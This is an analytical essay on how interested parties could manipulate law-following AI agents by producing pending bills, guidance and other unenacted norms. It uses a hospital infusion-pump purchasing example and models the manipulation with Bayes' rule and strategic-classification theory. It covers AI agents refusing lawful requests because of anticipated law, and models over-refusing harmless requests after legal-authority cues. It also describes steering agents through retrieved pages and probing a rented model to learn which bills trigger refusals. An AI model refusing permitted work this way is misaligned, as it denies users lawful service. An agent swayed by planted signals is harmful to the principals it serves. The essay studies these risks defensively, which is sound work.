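# Strategic manipulation of AI deference to anticipated and soft law

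## Law-following AI and norms that are not yet law

Law-following AI is a proposal to design AI agents that obey the law even when their users would prefer otherwise. These agents carry out computer tasks for a person or organisation with little supervision. When such an agent looks up what the law requires, it will also find many texts that resemble law but bind nobody, such as bills still in committee, agency guidance, technical standards and scholars' forecasts of court rulings. If the agent gives these texts weight, people with a stake in its decisions have a reason to produce more of them or to alter existing ones in their favour. Strategic manipulation of AI deference means steering AI systems in this way, through norms that no legislature has enacted. Nobody has yet documented a case involving a law-following AI. The concern is inferred from experiments on existing AI systems and from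 the long record of people influencing legislatures, regulators and courts.

### What makes an agent law-following

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the proposal. It considers agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and argues that in high-stakes settings, especially in government, such agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the bounds of the law. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, says that an agent should refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. For example, an agent told to recover a debt should do so without breaking into the debtor's email.

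Researchers call an AI system intent-aligned when it reliably does what its principal, the person giving it instructions, wants. Because some principals want illegal things, even a perfectly intent-aligned system might break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues call a loyal agent with no legal constraint an "AI henchman". It considers the law only for the consequences to its principal. It avoids a wrong that the victim could easily trace, since its principal might have to pay, but commits one that nobody will notice. A law-following agent instead treats the law as a side constraint, a limit on what it will do for its principal even when breaking the law would be to the principal's advantage. The limit is not absolute, because the proposal allows some legal risk. The proposal also leaves open which laws should count beyond the core of constitutional, criminal and tort law.

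In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say they have no strong opinions on how to regulate agents that work for private principals. They make firm demands only for agents that exercise the state's coercive powers, such as surveillance and prosecution.

Older scholarship on computers and legal compliance imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to read laws in ordinary language, search for changes to them, and consult a lawyer in hard cases. These abilities are a large part of why the proposal is plausible, but they also create the opening for manipulation. A pending bill may considerably influence an agent that reads legal material and forms a judgment, though it would have no effect on a program that runs on a fixed list of coded rules.

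### Anticipated law and soft law

An unenacted norm is a rule or standard that is not legally binding when the AI acts. Some unenacted norms are anticipated law, which people expect to become binding later. The Council of Europe's convention on AI was an example on 5 September 2024, when, as LexBlog reported, the EU, the UK, the US and seven other states signed it. It would enter into force only some months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, had ratified it.

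Other unenacted norms are soft law, which consists of instruments meant to guide conduct without binding anyone. *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard that sets out technical and organisational measures for managing AI. The standard is meant to set expectations, and it can do so without ever becoming a statute.

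A forecast that a bill will pass can be checked, usually within a year or two. Soft law can't be checked this way, and a guidance document can shape conduct for decades without anyone voting on it. Some documents are hard to classify. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding, but they interpret the EU's binding AI Act, including how far it reaches. Lawfare's *Proceedings* mention the Commission's view that the ban on purposefully manipulative techniques covers AI systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. An agent that consults the guidelines is therefore reading a mix of law and official opinion about it.

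Deference here means giving a norm weight because of its source, regardless of whether one agrees with it. An agent that acts on a safety standard's reasoning because it finds that reasoning sound is not deferring.

### Reasons to look ahead

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on using law to guide AI systems, describes a "pacing problem" in which legal responses to new technology tend to come after the event, too late to work. The lag may be worse for AI agents than for people, since legislators wrote most laws with human limits in mind, and conduct that is harmless in one person can do damage at the speed and scale of software. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that society will have to make new laws for these agents as the technology changes. Until those laws pass, an agent that heeds only enacted law may do anything legislators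 have not yet banned, including things they are clearly about to ban.

A related worry is that an agent may keep acting for years on an outdated version of the law. Kolt and colleagues count law's capacity for change as an advantage, because the standard an AI system is meant to follow changes whenever a legislature amends a statute. But they add that somebody must keep updating the legal materials the system uses and the tests of its compliance.

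This argument proves less than it seems to. An out-of-date statute book can be corrected with the current one, without considering next year's bills. But anticipating legal change still matters for decisions that outlast the rules in force when an agent makes them. An agent that signs a ten-year lease, or buys equipment with a long service life, commits its principal under future law as well as current law. Careful people already allow for this. A company lawyer who expects something to be banned next spring will not recommend a five-year contract for it. In discussing their proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues also consider one kind of foresight, having an agent act on its prediction of how a court would decide.

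Even an agent confined to enacted law may also need to consider norms that are not yet law, because much enacted law depends on what is reasonable. Lawfare's *Proceedings* describe research in which jurors, judging whether someone was negligent in failing to take a precaution, tended to give far more weight to how common the precaution was than to what it cost or how well it worked. Large language models showed the same tendency. If common practice bears on what the law of negligence requires, then an industry standard is evidence about binding law, and an agent that ignored it could get that law wrong.

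### The case for enacted law only

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as a constraint on AI partly because enactment gives law legitimacy. Their other reasons are practical. People broadly agree that the authoritative sources of law are the constitution, statutes, regulations and decided cases. Legal rules are usually clearer than moral maxims, and courts can settle disagreements about what a rule means.

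The argument for law-following AI relies on features of enacted law that unenacted norms mostly lack. There is no agreed list of the bills that deserve notice, drafts change from week to week, and no court will rule on whether an agent gave a consultation paper its proper weight. To that extent, the argument is also one against having AI follow much besides law. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) comes close to this strict position for agents that states deploy. It proposes that these agents refuse any action that violates a designated treaty, which the states concerned have negotiated and accepted. The treaty's text should be stable and certified, so that everyone knows in advance which document counts.

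Users also have reason to object when an agent refuses a lawful request because it expects the law to change. O'Keefe and colleagues describe how, in early 2024, Google's Gemini refused to generate pictures of a white couple while producing them for couples of other races. They take the backlash as a sign of how contentious it is for an AI system to override lawful requests because of values that its developer chose. A refusal based on a bill that later fails to pass would invite much the same complaint. The company lawyer in the earlier example warns the client, and the client decides. An agent that served only its user's interests would offer the same warning, so this kind of foresight does not require a law-following design. An agent that refuses because of anticipated law needs separate justification.

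A last objection is that law-following AI could be too rigid. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings*, participants in the Cambridge workshop worried that automated compliance could give force to rarely enforced rules in ways legislators never intended. The worry is greater for soft law, because people who draft guidance usually count on readers to depart from it where it fits badly. Agents that never depart from it would turn a recommendation into a rule without anyone having decided to make it one.

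On balance, there is a good case for letting an agent notice norms that are not yet law, because it needs them to warn its user, plan long commitments and interpret words like "reasonable". Letting it refuse a lawful instruction because of such a norm is much harder to justify, and the justification must depend on special circumstances.

### Unfinished law with real effects

Legal systems have marked out a few such circumstances. The best known is in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose article 18 Kritsiotis sets out in full in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty’s Object and Purpose*. Under article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The same duty applies to a state that has consented to be bound and is waiting for the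 treaty to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. For example, a state that has signed an agreement to return a looted painting need not hand it over before ratifying, but may not burn the painting. Rydberg describes article 18 as the only rule of positive international law that restrains states while they are becoming parties to treaties, and finds its limits unclear.

A European Union directive sets a result that member states must achieve through their own legislation by a deadline. The time before the deadline is called the transposition period. In 1992, about a year before the deadline for a new EU waste directive, the government of Wallonia, in Belgium, issued an order on hazardous waste, and an environmental association challenged it. In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (1997), the Court of Justice held that a member state need not implement a directive early, but must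 not adopt measures during the transposition period that are liable to seriously compromise the result the directive requires.

These duties are real but limited. They forbid sabotage but do not require early compliance, and they bind states, not businesses choosing what to buy. Each also depends on a formal act, either the state's own signature or the EU institutions' adoption of a directive with a deadline. A bill filed by a single legislator has none of these features, nor does a draft code of practice. The precedents would therefore support an agent that declines to undermine a nearly finished law, but they offer little support for one that treats every proposal as a reason to refuse.

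### The problem, and a case to test it on

To change the conduct of an agent that follows only enacted law, someone has to change the law or how courts interpret it. An agent that also acts on norms before they become binding has to judge them from signs such as a bill number, a regulator's letterhead, a pending lawsuit, or a run of articles that treat a rule as settled. Anyone who can produce those signs can influence the agent, whether or not the norm ever becomes law. The signs need not be forged, since a real bill with a sponsor can have no prospect of passing.

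O'Keefe and colleagues see a version of this danger in binding law. They expect that if one district judge could change how every law-following AI interprets a law, the pressure on judges would grow with the stakes. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. A judge at least holds an insulated office, and higher courts can correct the ruling, but a trade association's draft standard has neither protection.

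Suppose that many hospitals leave their purchasing to law-following AI agents that also give some weight to unenacted norms. No law bars the hospitals from buying refurbished infusion pumps, devices that deliver fluids or drugs into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Refurbished pumps are cheaper than new ones, and a company that makes new pumps is losing sales. It wants the agents to avoid refurbished pumps. The company may be right about safety despite its self-interest, because a badly restored pump can kill a patient.

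A hospital tells its agent to buy the cheapest pumps that meet its clinical requirements, which turn out to be refurbished models. An agent that served only the hospital's intent would buy them. A law-following agent that considered only enacted law would also buy them, after checking that no statute or regulation prohibited the purchase. An agent that looked beyond enacted law might decline if it concluded that a ban was coming or that regulators disapproved of refurbished pumps. A manufacturer of new pumps can campaign for a ban, but it can also supply material that would lead an agent to either conclusion even if no ban passes.

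## How unenacted norms reach an AI system's decisions

The pump manufacturer's material can influence the hospitals' agents only if it reaches them. These agents run on language models, and a norm can enter a language model's decisions by four routes: the vast body of text it learns from in pre-training, the written principles its developer trains it on in post-training, the instructions added by the firm that deploys it, and the documents the agent looks up as it works. The routes differ in who can add material through them, how long a change lasts, and whether the agent can still tell, when it makes a decision, that a norm was never law.

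### Pre-training text

During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents, many of them from the web. Anyone who publishes online can contribute to that collection, so someone could plant text there, though the developer decides what to gather and filter out. Even without planted text, a model probably learns much of what it knows about unfinished law from news reports, law firms' newsletters and the trade press.

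The model retains what it has learned until the developer retrains or replaces it. A bill that was in committee when the developer stopped collecting text may have died since, but the model will not have changed.

A norm's legal status is easily lost in training. Each passage slightly alters the numbers that make up the model, and the model keeps no record of which document caused which change. Suppose a thousand journalists write that refurbished infusion pumps will soon be banned, and three of them add that the bill has no co-sponsors. The model will probably learn the prediction better than the qualification. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), de Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, explains the difficulty using the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A legal system has its own rules for recognising which norms are valid. A computer representation of law that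 omits those rules cannot distinguish valid norms from ones that are merely common in the documents.

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested what models remember about the law when they cannot look anything up. The benchmark has 120 questions, half on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and half on Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, each in both Arabic and English. Some ask which article governs a matter. Others are traps with no correct article, and the instructions always allowed a model to reply that no such article exists. Alrajeh tested three freely available models in July 2026 and collected 372 of a planned 720 responses before reaching free-use limits.

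When asked which GDPR article covered a topic, the models were right 94 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 7 to 40 per cent for the Saudi law, where most of their answers cited the wrong article. The language of the question made little difference. Alrajeh concludes that accuracy depends on how well the training text covers a particular law.

Two of the traps concerned legal status. A later amendment repealed Article 32 of the Saudi law, yet in two of four responses the models made up content for it. Other questions asked which article of the law sets a deadline that appears only in the implementing regulations, such as the 72 hours allowed for reporting a data breach. In six of nine responses, the models named an article. Their stated confidence did not help in spotting errors, since 91 per cent of all false citations in the study came with a self-reported confidence of at least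 0.8 out of 1.

The samples of four and nine responses are very small, and asking which article sets a deadline suggests that one does. The regulations are also binding, so the models confused two levels of law, which is a smaller error than mistaking a proposal for law. Still, the models confidently attributed a rule to a more authoritative source than the one it came from, and an error in that direction would suit an interested party.

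### The developer's written principles

In the usual method of post-training, as Kolt and colleagues describe it, people and other AI systems judge a model's answers against a specification, typically written by the developer. Training then favours the answers that fit the specification. Some systems can also consult it as they work.

Only the developer can use this route directly. Outsiders have to persuade the developer, which sometimes asks for their views. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the public statement of how it intends its models to behave, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. Such an exercise would be of little use to a manufacturer of infusion pumps, because a specification of this kind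 doesn't cover them, but it might be more useful to a group that wanted AI systems to respect a general code of conduct.

The text can change faster than the models do. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision on 18 August 2026, and the company published another on 29 October. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the October text and said it was exploring new ways to train them on it. *SpecEval* (2025) likewise reports significant gaps between what developers promise in these documents and how their models behave. Models may therefore take a while to follow a norm that a developer adopts, and those already in use may keep following one that it has dropped.

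OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a short section on complying with applicable laws. The model should operate within legal constraints, which may depend on where the developer and the user are. If local law requires the model to omit information, it must tell the user what kind is missing and why. Neither businesses nor users can override the section. The section does not mention agency guidance or pending law. The word "applicable" seems to exclude a bill in committee, but it does not settle how the model should treat a regulator's non-binding reading of a statute that does apply.

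The October 2026 revision kept most of this structure. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator thezvi, found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. OpenAI did change its account of what its highest-ranking rules are for, giving more emphasis to preventing violations of applicable laws. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds, from OpenAI's change log, that the new text includes principles on following relevant social norms. These principles may matter more for unenacted norms than the section on law does, because social norms do not need enactment, and an industry code or a regulator's recommendation is an obvious place to look for evidence of them. It is unclear whether OpenAI's models will use such documents in that way.

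Anticipated law can also affect a specification before any model sees it. One of OpenAI's stated goals is to keep its "license to operate" by avoiding legal and reputational harm, which gives the company reason to consider what rules legislators are likely to pass. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that these goals are not direct instructions to the model. Any forecasting would be done by the people who draft the document, and the model would receive only the resulting principle.

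Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its equivalent document a constitution. The original 2023 version took some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is soft law because the UN General Assembly adopted it in 1948 as a declaration, not a treaty. Post-training can completely remove a norm's legal status, as it did here. The constitution listed these principles alongside others inspired by Apple's terms of service, and the training process used them all in the same way, as tests for choosing between two answers. A model trained this way has learned to prefer certain answers, so any deference to the declaration was Anthropic's, not the model's.

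Anthropic's revised constitution, published in January 2026, does not incorporate texts of this kind, and thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules. Unenacted norms can still reach Claude's decisions, because Anthropic asks Claude to work as a conscientious professional would, which includes attending to relevant standards, procedures and policies as well as laws. Anthropic also warns that laws may change in ways that make harmful concentrations of power more likely, and it wants Claude to support checks and balances even where no law requires them.

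### Instructions from the deploying firm

A business that builds an agent on another company's model gives it standing instructions, usually called a system prompt. (OpenAI calls them developer messages and reserves the word "system" for its own messages.) OpenAI ranks these instructions above the user's requests but below its own rules. Kolt and colleagues suggest the system prompt as one place to specify how an agent should decide which country's law applies.

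A hospital's compliance office might instruct its AI purchasing agent never to buy equipment against a regulator's advice. The instruction would turn that advice into a rule for the agent, which would then have no reason to ask whether the advice was binding. The hospital is entitled to do this. It could also forbid refurbished pumps because its director dislikes them, and an agent that complied would be doing what its principal wanted. The problem arises when the hospital did not mean to make the advice binding. A busy compliance office may adopt a ready-made policy from a consultant, a software vendor or a trade association, and the policy may list legal requirements and recommended practices together as things the agent must do.

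The firm can change such an instruction in minutes, but it will last until someone thinks to review it. However, OpenAI lets an instruction pass some of its authority to other text, so a hospital could tell its agent to follow the device regulator's current guidance. New guidance would then change the agent's instructions the day it came out, without anyone at the hospital editing the prompt, so anyone who had influenced the regulator would also have influenced those instructions.

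A prompt can also change a model's behaviour by mentioning legal authority, without stating any rule. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, gave four small open models 1,000 requests that look alarming but are harmless, 200 in each of five categories such as violence and illegal conduct. They sent each request alone, then again after an opening line in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer, or legal counsel working for a national supreme court on an official case. They also tried a line telling the model to ignore its usual restrictions.

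The two legal openings multiplied refusals by between 2 and 20. Llama 3.1 refused one of the 200 sexual-content requests without an opening, and 15 when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. For Apertus, the defence-lawyer opening raised the figure from 4 to 34. Two models refused more often after a polite claim of legal authority than after the open attempt to switch off their restrictions. When the researchers then tried 30 real legal documents, Llama's refusals in English rose from 3 to 16. Qwen 3 hardly ever refused, with or without an opening.

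A lawyer who explains why she needs help with an unpleasant document should, if anything, get more help. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that these requests are already close to the limit of what safety training teaches models to refuse, and that mentioning authority pushes them past that limit. The opening line identified the person asking and contained no ruling, so the models were not deferring to a court in the sense that matters here. But the finding shows that official-sounding legal language can make a model refuse a harmless request even when it conveys no law. The supreme-court opening had a large effect on Apertus in French and almost none in German, so anyone hoping to exploit such cues would have trouble predicting the results.

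### Retrieval

Retrieval, the fetching of documents at the time of a question, is the most open of the four routes. If an agent searches the web, anyone whose page ranks well can put text in front of it, and the page can take effect as soon as the search tool finds it. Each fetch may affect only one task, but while the page stays online, every hospital agent that asks a similar question may fetch it again. Taking the page down quickly stops its effect through retrieval, but does not undo what a model has already learned from it in pre-training.

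Many retrieval systems split documents into passages and convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They convert the question in the same way and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. An act that bans hospitals from buying refurbished pumps and a bill that proposes the same ban may share nearly every word, so their embeddings will be nearly the same. Their legal status may appear only on the cover page or in the legislature's records, and the system can return the clause containing the ban without either.

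De Martim describes three things that similarity search tends to lose, one of which is a passage's place in its document. For example, a clause of the Brazilian constitution on religious bodies, read alone, mentions "temples of any cult" but not what happens to them. Only the article's opening words show that the clause belongs to a list of prohibitions on certain public authorities.

Similarity search also does not work out what the law was on a given date. An amending statute often gives only the new wording, so this requires applying a series of amendments in the right order. It also requires distinguishing the date a norm enters into force from the date it starts to have effects, which may be different. Nor can similarity search safely infer from news coverage or changing usage that a norm has lapsed, because only a recognised legal act can change the law.

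The last thing lost is the record of which institution did what to make a provision valid. For unenacted norms, this is the most serious loss, because a bill still lacks the final institutional act that would make it law.

De Martim argues that retrieval has changed how legal AI typically fails more than it has prevented failure. Earlier systems cited cases that did not exist, while systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date, incomplete or without the institutional backing the argument needs. The paper is a theoretical survey with no benchmark and deals mainly with statutes and constitutions, so it explains how a text's status could be lost but not how often this happens. The explanation fits Alrajeh's results, however, and Alrajeh also expects retrieval to fall short unless the collection records each text's legal rank and whether it has been amended.

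Kolt and colleagues propose regularly updated legal databases, one for each jurisdiction, which an agent would query as it works. Far fewer people could write to such a database than to the web, and its curators could label every entry with its legal status or leave bills out. If they left bills out, the hospital would get no warning of a coming ban.

Giving a model a legal text can change its answer considerably. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 multiple-choice questions on Bangladeshi statutes and put them to six small models. The models answered the questions either with no legal text or with five sections of the relevant act, one of which contained the answer. A model got credit only if it chose correctly under all four orderings of the options.

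Supplying the law raised accuracy by 14.7 to 19.3 percentage points for five of the six models. The best of them, Qwen3.5-4B, went from 76.7 to 94 per cent. Replacing the section that held the answer with another from the same act lowered the five models' accuracy by 8 to 15.3 points. They were therefore using the content of the right section, not merely benefiting from the presence of legal text. The smallest Llama model did not benefit from the law. Further training on more than 1,700 legal examples did not detectably increase how much the models relied on the section they were given.

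Every section in this experiment was genuine law, so it was correct for a model to use it. The result raises a concern when combined with de Martim's account. If a search tool returns a clause from a bill without the line that identifies it as a bill, a model that makes good use of supplied text may use that clause just as it would use enacted law. Mahadi and colleagues did not test this, since they never varied the legal status of the text they supplied.

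OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec has a rule that might seem to solve the problem. Web pages and other tool outputs have no authority by default, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. In one of OpenAI's examples, a web page contains an instruction for language models to add a certain link to their answers, and the model should leave the link out. The same rule would apply to a page with an instruction for AI agents not to buy refurbished pumps.

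The rule does much less about a bill, which contains no orders for the agent. A bill is evidence of what the law may become, and the rule lets the agent use it as information but does not set how much weight to give it. OpenAI adds that a model should not trust a random web page at all. That would be a reason to discount an anonymous blog post about the bill, but hardly a reason to discount the bill itself on a legislature's website.

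### An experiment nobody has run

No one has published a test of whether models or agents treat pending, withdrawn and enacted rules differently. In a simple test, researchers could ask an agent to make a lawful purchase of pumps for a hospital and give it a document containing a ban. They would change only the line stating the document's status, so that the same ban appeared as an act in force, a bill passed by one chamber, a bill filed last week or a bill withdrawn by its sponsor. They would record whether the agent bought the pumps, warned the hospital or refused. They should also ask the agent what status it thought the document had.

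The answer to that question would show whether an agent refuses because it mistakes the bill for law or refuses even though it knows the bill is pending. Alrajeh's results make the mistake plausible for a model that works from memory on a law it knows poorly. The best agents of late 2026 may seldom make it, since they are far more capable than the models in any of these studies and can usually check a bill's status with one more search. The experiments provide no evidence about knowing refusals, because none of them asked a model to choose between a user's lawful request and a norm it knew was unenacted.

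Better legal records would help an agent that had misclassified the bill as law, but not one that had correctly classified it as unenacted and still refused. That refusal would come from the agent's deference rule, the explicit or learned rule that sets how much weight it gives each kind of norm.

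## Why steering deference can cost less than changing the law

A deference rule comes down to comparing a number with a threshold. Under a status-based rule, the number is a weight that depends on the formal stage a norm has reached. The agent acts on the norm if

weight of the norm's stage ≥ threshold

Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent gives a weight of 0.1 to a filed bill, 0.5 to a bill that has passed one chamber, and 1 to an act in force. It refuses a purchase if any norm against the purchase has a weight of 0.4 or more. The agent would keep buying refurbished infusion pumps while a bill to ban them was in committee, and would stop the day one chamber passed the bill.

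Under a forecast-based rule, the number is the estimated chance that the norm will become binding, given whatever the agent has found out about it:

P(binding | evidence) ≥ threshold

The evidence might include the bill's stage, its sponsors, press coverage and betting odds.

Few real agents will follow a rule this neat, but the formulas show what an interested party would have to achieve. It must get a proposal to a particular stage to trigger a status-based rule, whereas anything that shifts the estimate will help with a forecast-based rule, although the effect of each action is harder to predict.

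### The payoffs from steering and from legislating

The pump manufacturer's payoff from steering the hospitals' agents is

N × g − C

where N is the number of AI decisions that its signals change, g is its gain from each, and C is the cost of the signals, including any harm to its reputation if the scheme comes out. Its expected payoff from campaigning for a real ban is

q × G − K

where q is the amount by which the campaign raises the chance of enactment, G is the value of the ban to the company, and K is the cost of the campaign.

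Suppose, using invented figures, that the manufacturer could spend $300,000 on signals that make agents expect a ban, and that these would change 4,000 purchases, each worth $1,500 in extra profit. Steering would then earn it $5.7 million. An actual statutory ban would be worth more, say $60 million, because it would bind every hospital and last for years. But if a campaign for the ban costs $8 million and raises the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, the manufacturer would lose $2 million on average, so it would fund only the signals.

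If the campaign raised the chance by 25 points instead, it would be worth $7 million and lobbying would be the better investment. Steering is therefore most attractive relative to lobbying when a norm is unlikely to become law, which is also when an agent has the least reason to heed it. A company can also do both, since a filed bill is a first step towards a ban and a signal to agents. A company that is already lobbying gets the signal almost free.

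*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a similar choice faced by people whom a firm's algorithm accepts or rejects. They can make a real improvement, which guarantees acceptance, or manipulate their data, which is easier but may fail. When improvement is hard enough, everyone who acts at all chooses manipulation. Changing the firm's rule shifts the point at which people start to act, but the general pattern of choices depends on how hard each option is and how well it works. By analogy, adjusting an agent's threshold may change which bills are worth filing without making the manufacturer prefer real legislation.

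### What a filed bill is worth as evidence

A forecast-based rule guards against hopeless bills only if the forecast accounts for the possibility that people file bills to influence it. Otherwise, the forecast will be too high.

Take 1,000 possible bans, of which 20, or 2 per cent, will become law. (These figures are also invented, and real bills' chances vary widely.) When the agent checks, legislators have filed bills for 18 of those 20, or 90 per cent, and for 147 of the other 980, or 15 per cent. Of the 165 filed bills, 18 will become law, so a filing lifts the chance from 2 per cent to about 11 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

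P(law | filed) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.15) ≈ 0.11

Now suppose companies discover that agents refuse purchases once the chance of a ban reaches 10 per cent, and they arrange for more bills to be filed. Bills now exist for 588 of the 980 bans that will never pass, or 60 per cent. Only 18 of the 606 bills will become law, so the chance that any one of them will is about 3 per cent. An agent that has not noticed the change still calculates 11 per cent and refuses in all 606 cases. The number of bans that never pass but still lead it to refuse purchases has risen from 147 to 588.

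The agent could not detect this mistake by looking at any one bill, because every bill is real. Only the share of doomed proposals that get filed has changed, and measuring that requires records of many bills over time.

Correcting the figure to 3 per cent also has a drawback, because the agent then stops reacting to any filed bill, including the 18 that will become law. The hospital loses a warning it used to have. If 90 per cent of doomed bans were filed, a filing would no longer help predict whether a ban will pass.

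### Why informative signals wear out

The economist Michael Spence gave the classic account of trustworthy signals in 1973. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) restates his condition: a signal can reveal a quality perfectly if it is easier to send for those who have more of that quality. Winning a vote of a whole chamber comes fairly close to meeting this condition, because a popular bill can do it far more easily than an unpopular one. Filing a bill does not, because a hopeless bill is about as easy to file as a popular one.

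A press release predicting a ban is weaker still. Economists call it cheap talk, a message that costs the sender nothing and commits it to nothing. Listeners can learn from cheap talk only to the extent that they and the speaker want the same thing. A company selling new pumps and a hospital looking for the cheapest safe ones want different things.

Signal-jamming, the economists' term for hidden effort to distort a signal that someone else relies on, can continue even after the observer knows about it. Suppose the agent uses the correct filing rate of 60 per cent and, instead of applying a cut-off, gives each ban a weight proportional to its chance of passing. A ban with a bill behind it now has a 3 per cent chance, and one without has only about 0.5 per cent. The manufacturer still wants a bill, because without one the agent would give the ban even less weight. The extra filings don't deceive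 the agent, but they leave it less well informed than it was before.

Goodhart's law covers all these cases. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In the example, a filing is fairly good evidence of coming law until agents start acting on it. Kolt and colleagues similarly worry that developers who aim for high scores on tests of legal compliance may end up with systems that break the law in ways the tests miss.

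Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model this kind of gaming in *Strategic Classification* as a two-player game. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant, who knows the rule, can then change the features it examines. Jury's score is the share of its decisions that are correct for people's original features. Contestant's score is the benefit of acceptance minus the cost of the changes. In one example, a school admits pupils by the number of books in their home, which predicts success, and parents respond by filling the attic with books nobody reads.

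A developer that sets a deference rule is in Jury's position, and the manufacturer is in Contestant's. The manufacturer will pay up to N × g to get a bill past the rule's threshold, so the developer can set the threshold high enough that gaming costs more than it brings in. When Hardt and colleagues tested this approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network, their classifier beat a standard one even with only a little gaming. They also proved that a near-best rule is easy to compute for some kinds of cost functions, but that even approximating the best rule is intractable in general.

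They doubt that secrecy is a lasting solution, because outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces. That might be easy here, since the manufacturer could rent the same model the hospitals use, show it several draft bills, and pay only for the kind of bill that made it refuse.

Frankel and Kartik ask how much weight a decision-maker should give a signal when people game it. In their model the signal equals the true quality plus a boost from gaming, and the boost grows with the weight the decision-maker gives the signal. People differ in how well they can game, so the decision-maker cannot just subtract the boost. In one illustration, a naive decision-maker uses a weight of 1, which was right before the gaming began. Another keeps re-estimating from new data and settles at 0.7. A third does best by committing in advance to 0.6, even though the resulting data, which is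 less distorted by gaming, would justify 0.75. Slightly underweighting the signal loses little accuracy, and the reduction in gaming more than makes up for the loss.

For AI agents, correcting the forecast from 11 to 3 per cent may therefore not be enough. The best policy may be to react to filings even less than the corrected forecast warrants. Competition makes that hard to sustain. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that underused credit data would fall behind its rivals. Likewise, a developer whose agents gave too little weight to pending bills would provide slightly worse warnings than its competitors, who would share the benefit of the drop in strategic filing.

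### One rule in many copies

People also comply early with laws that may never be adopted, and companies have always had reason to exaggerate how close a rule is to adoption. AI agents could make this exaggeration more profitable, mainly by increasing N.

Suppose 1,000 human purchasing managers would each avoid refurbished pumps if they thought the chance of a ban exceeded a personal cut-off, and these cut-offs were spread evenly from 0 to 50 per cent. A filing that raises everyone's estimate from 2 to 11 per cent changes the decisions of about 180 of them. If 1,000 AI agents running on the same model share a cut-off of 10 per cent, the same filing changes all 1,000 decisions. If their shared cut-off is 12 per cent, it changes none, but a manufacturer that has tested the model will know this before paying for the filing.

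Agents can also react to a bill sooner than people can. A manager may hear about it from a colleague or a trade magazine months after it is filed, while an agent that searches the legislature's website for each purchase may find it the day after. So even a bill that dies within weeks could affect some orders.

When an agent is too cautious, there may be nobody to challenge its decision. A company that loses sales to a real ban can attack the ban in court. If an agent leaves refurbished pumps off its shortlist, the refurbisher may never learn why the orders stopped, nor the hospital that it could have paid less. The Cambridge workshop on law-following AI discussed a right of appeal, but in Lawfare's account the discussion concerned agents accused of breaking a legal duty. An agent that is too cautious breaks no duty, and its refusal produces no ruling to appeal against. Kolt and colleagues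 warn more generally that AI systems that never contest entrenched readings of the law would create new problems, because law improves partly through people's ability to resist it.

It is uncertain how uniform AI decisions will be across hospitals. Hospitals may use models from several developers, with different instructions and search tools, and each difference reduces the number of decisions that one signal can change. Uniformity also makes the problem easier to fix, because a developer that discovers it can correct every copy of its model in one update, whereas retraining 1,000 managers would take much longer.

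### Rivals and wary forecasters

Refurbishers can send signals too, by finding a legislator to oppose the ban publicly or publishing evidence that properly restored pumps are safe. If agents take this into account, the manufacturer must spend more for less effect. But the refurbishers first have to notice that agents are turning them down, and then find the money to respond. Hospitals have even less reason to organise, since each loses only the difference in price on a few pumps.

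Delay could weaken the opposition further. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) summarises research on performative prediction, in which an algorithm's repeated decisions can change the population it evaluates. If agents avoid refurbished pumps for long enough because they expect a ban, some refurbishers may close, which would leave fewer companies to fight the ban and make it more likely to pass.

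A forecaster that accounts for gaming would be a stronger check. With the figures used earlier and a cut-off of 10 per cent, an agent that always had the current filing rate would stop reacting once bills existed for more than about 16.5 per cent of the bans that will never become law. Strategic filing could add only about 1.5 points to the natural rate of 15 per cent before it stopped working. For it to still work at 60 per cent, agents and the people who maintain them would have to be slow to detect the increase.

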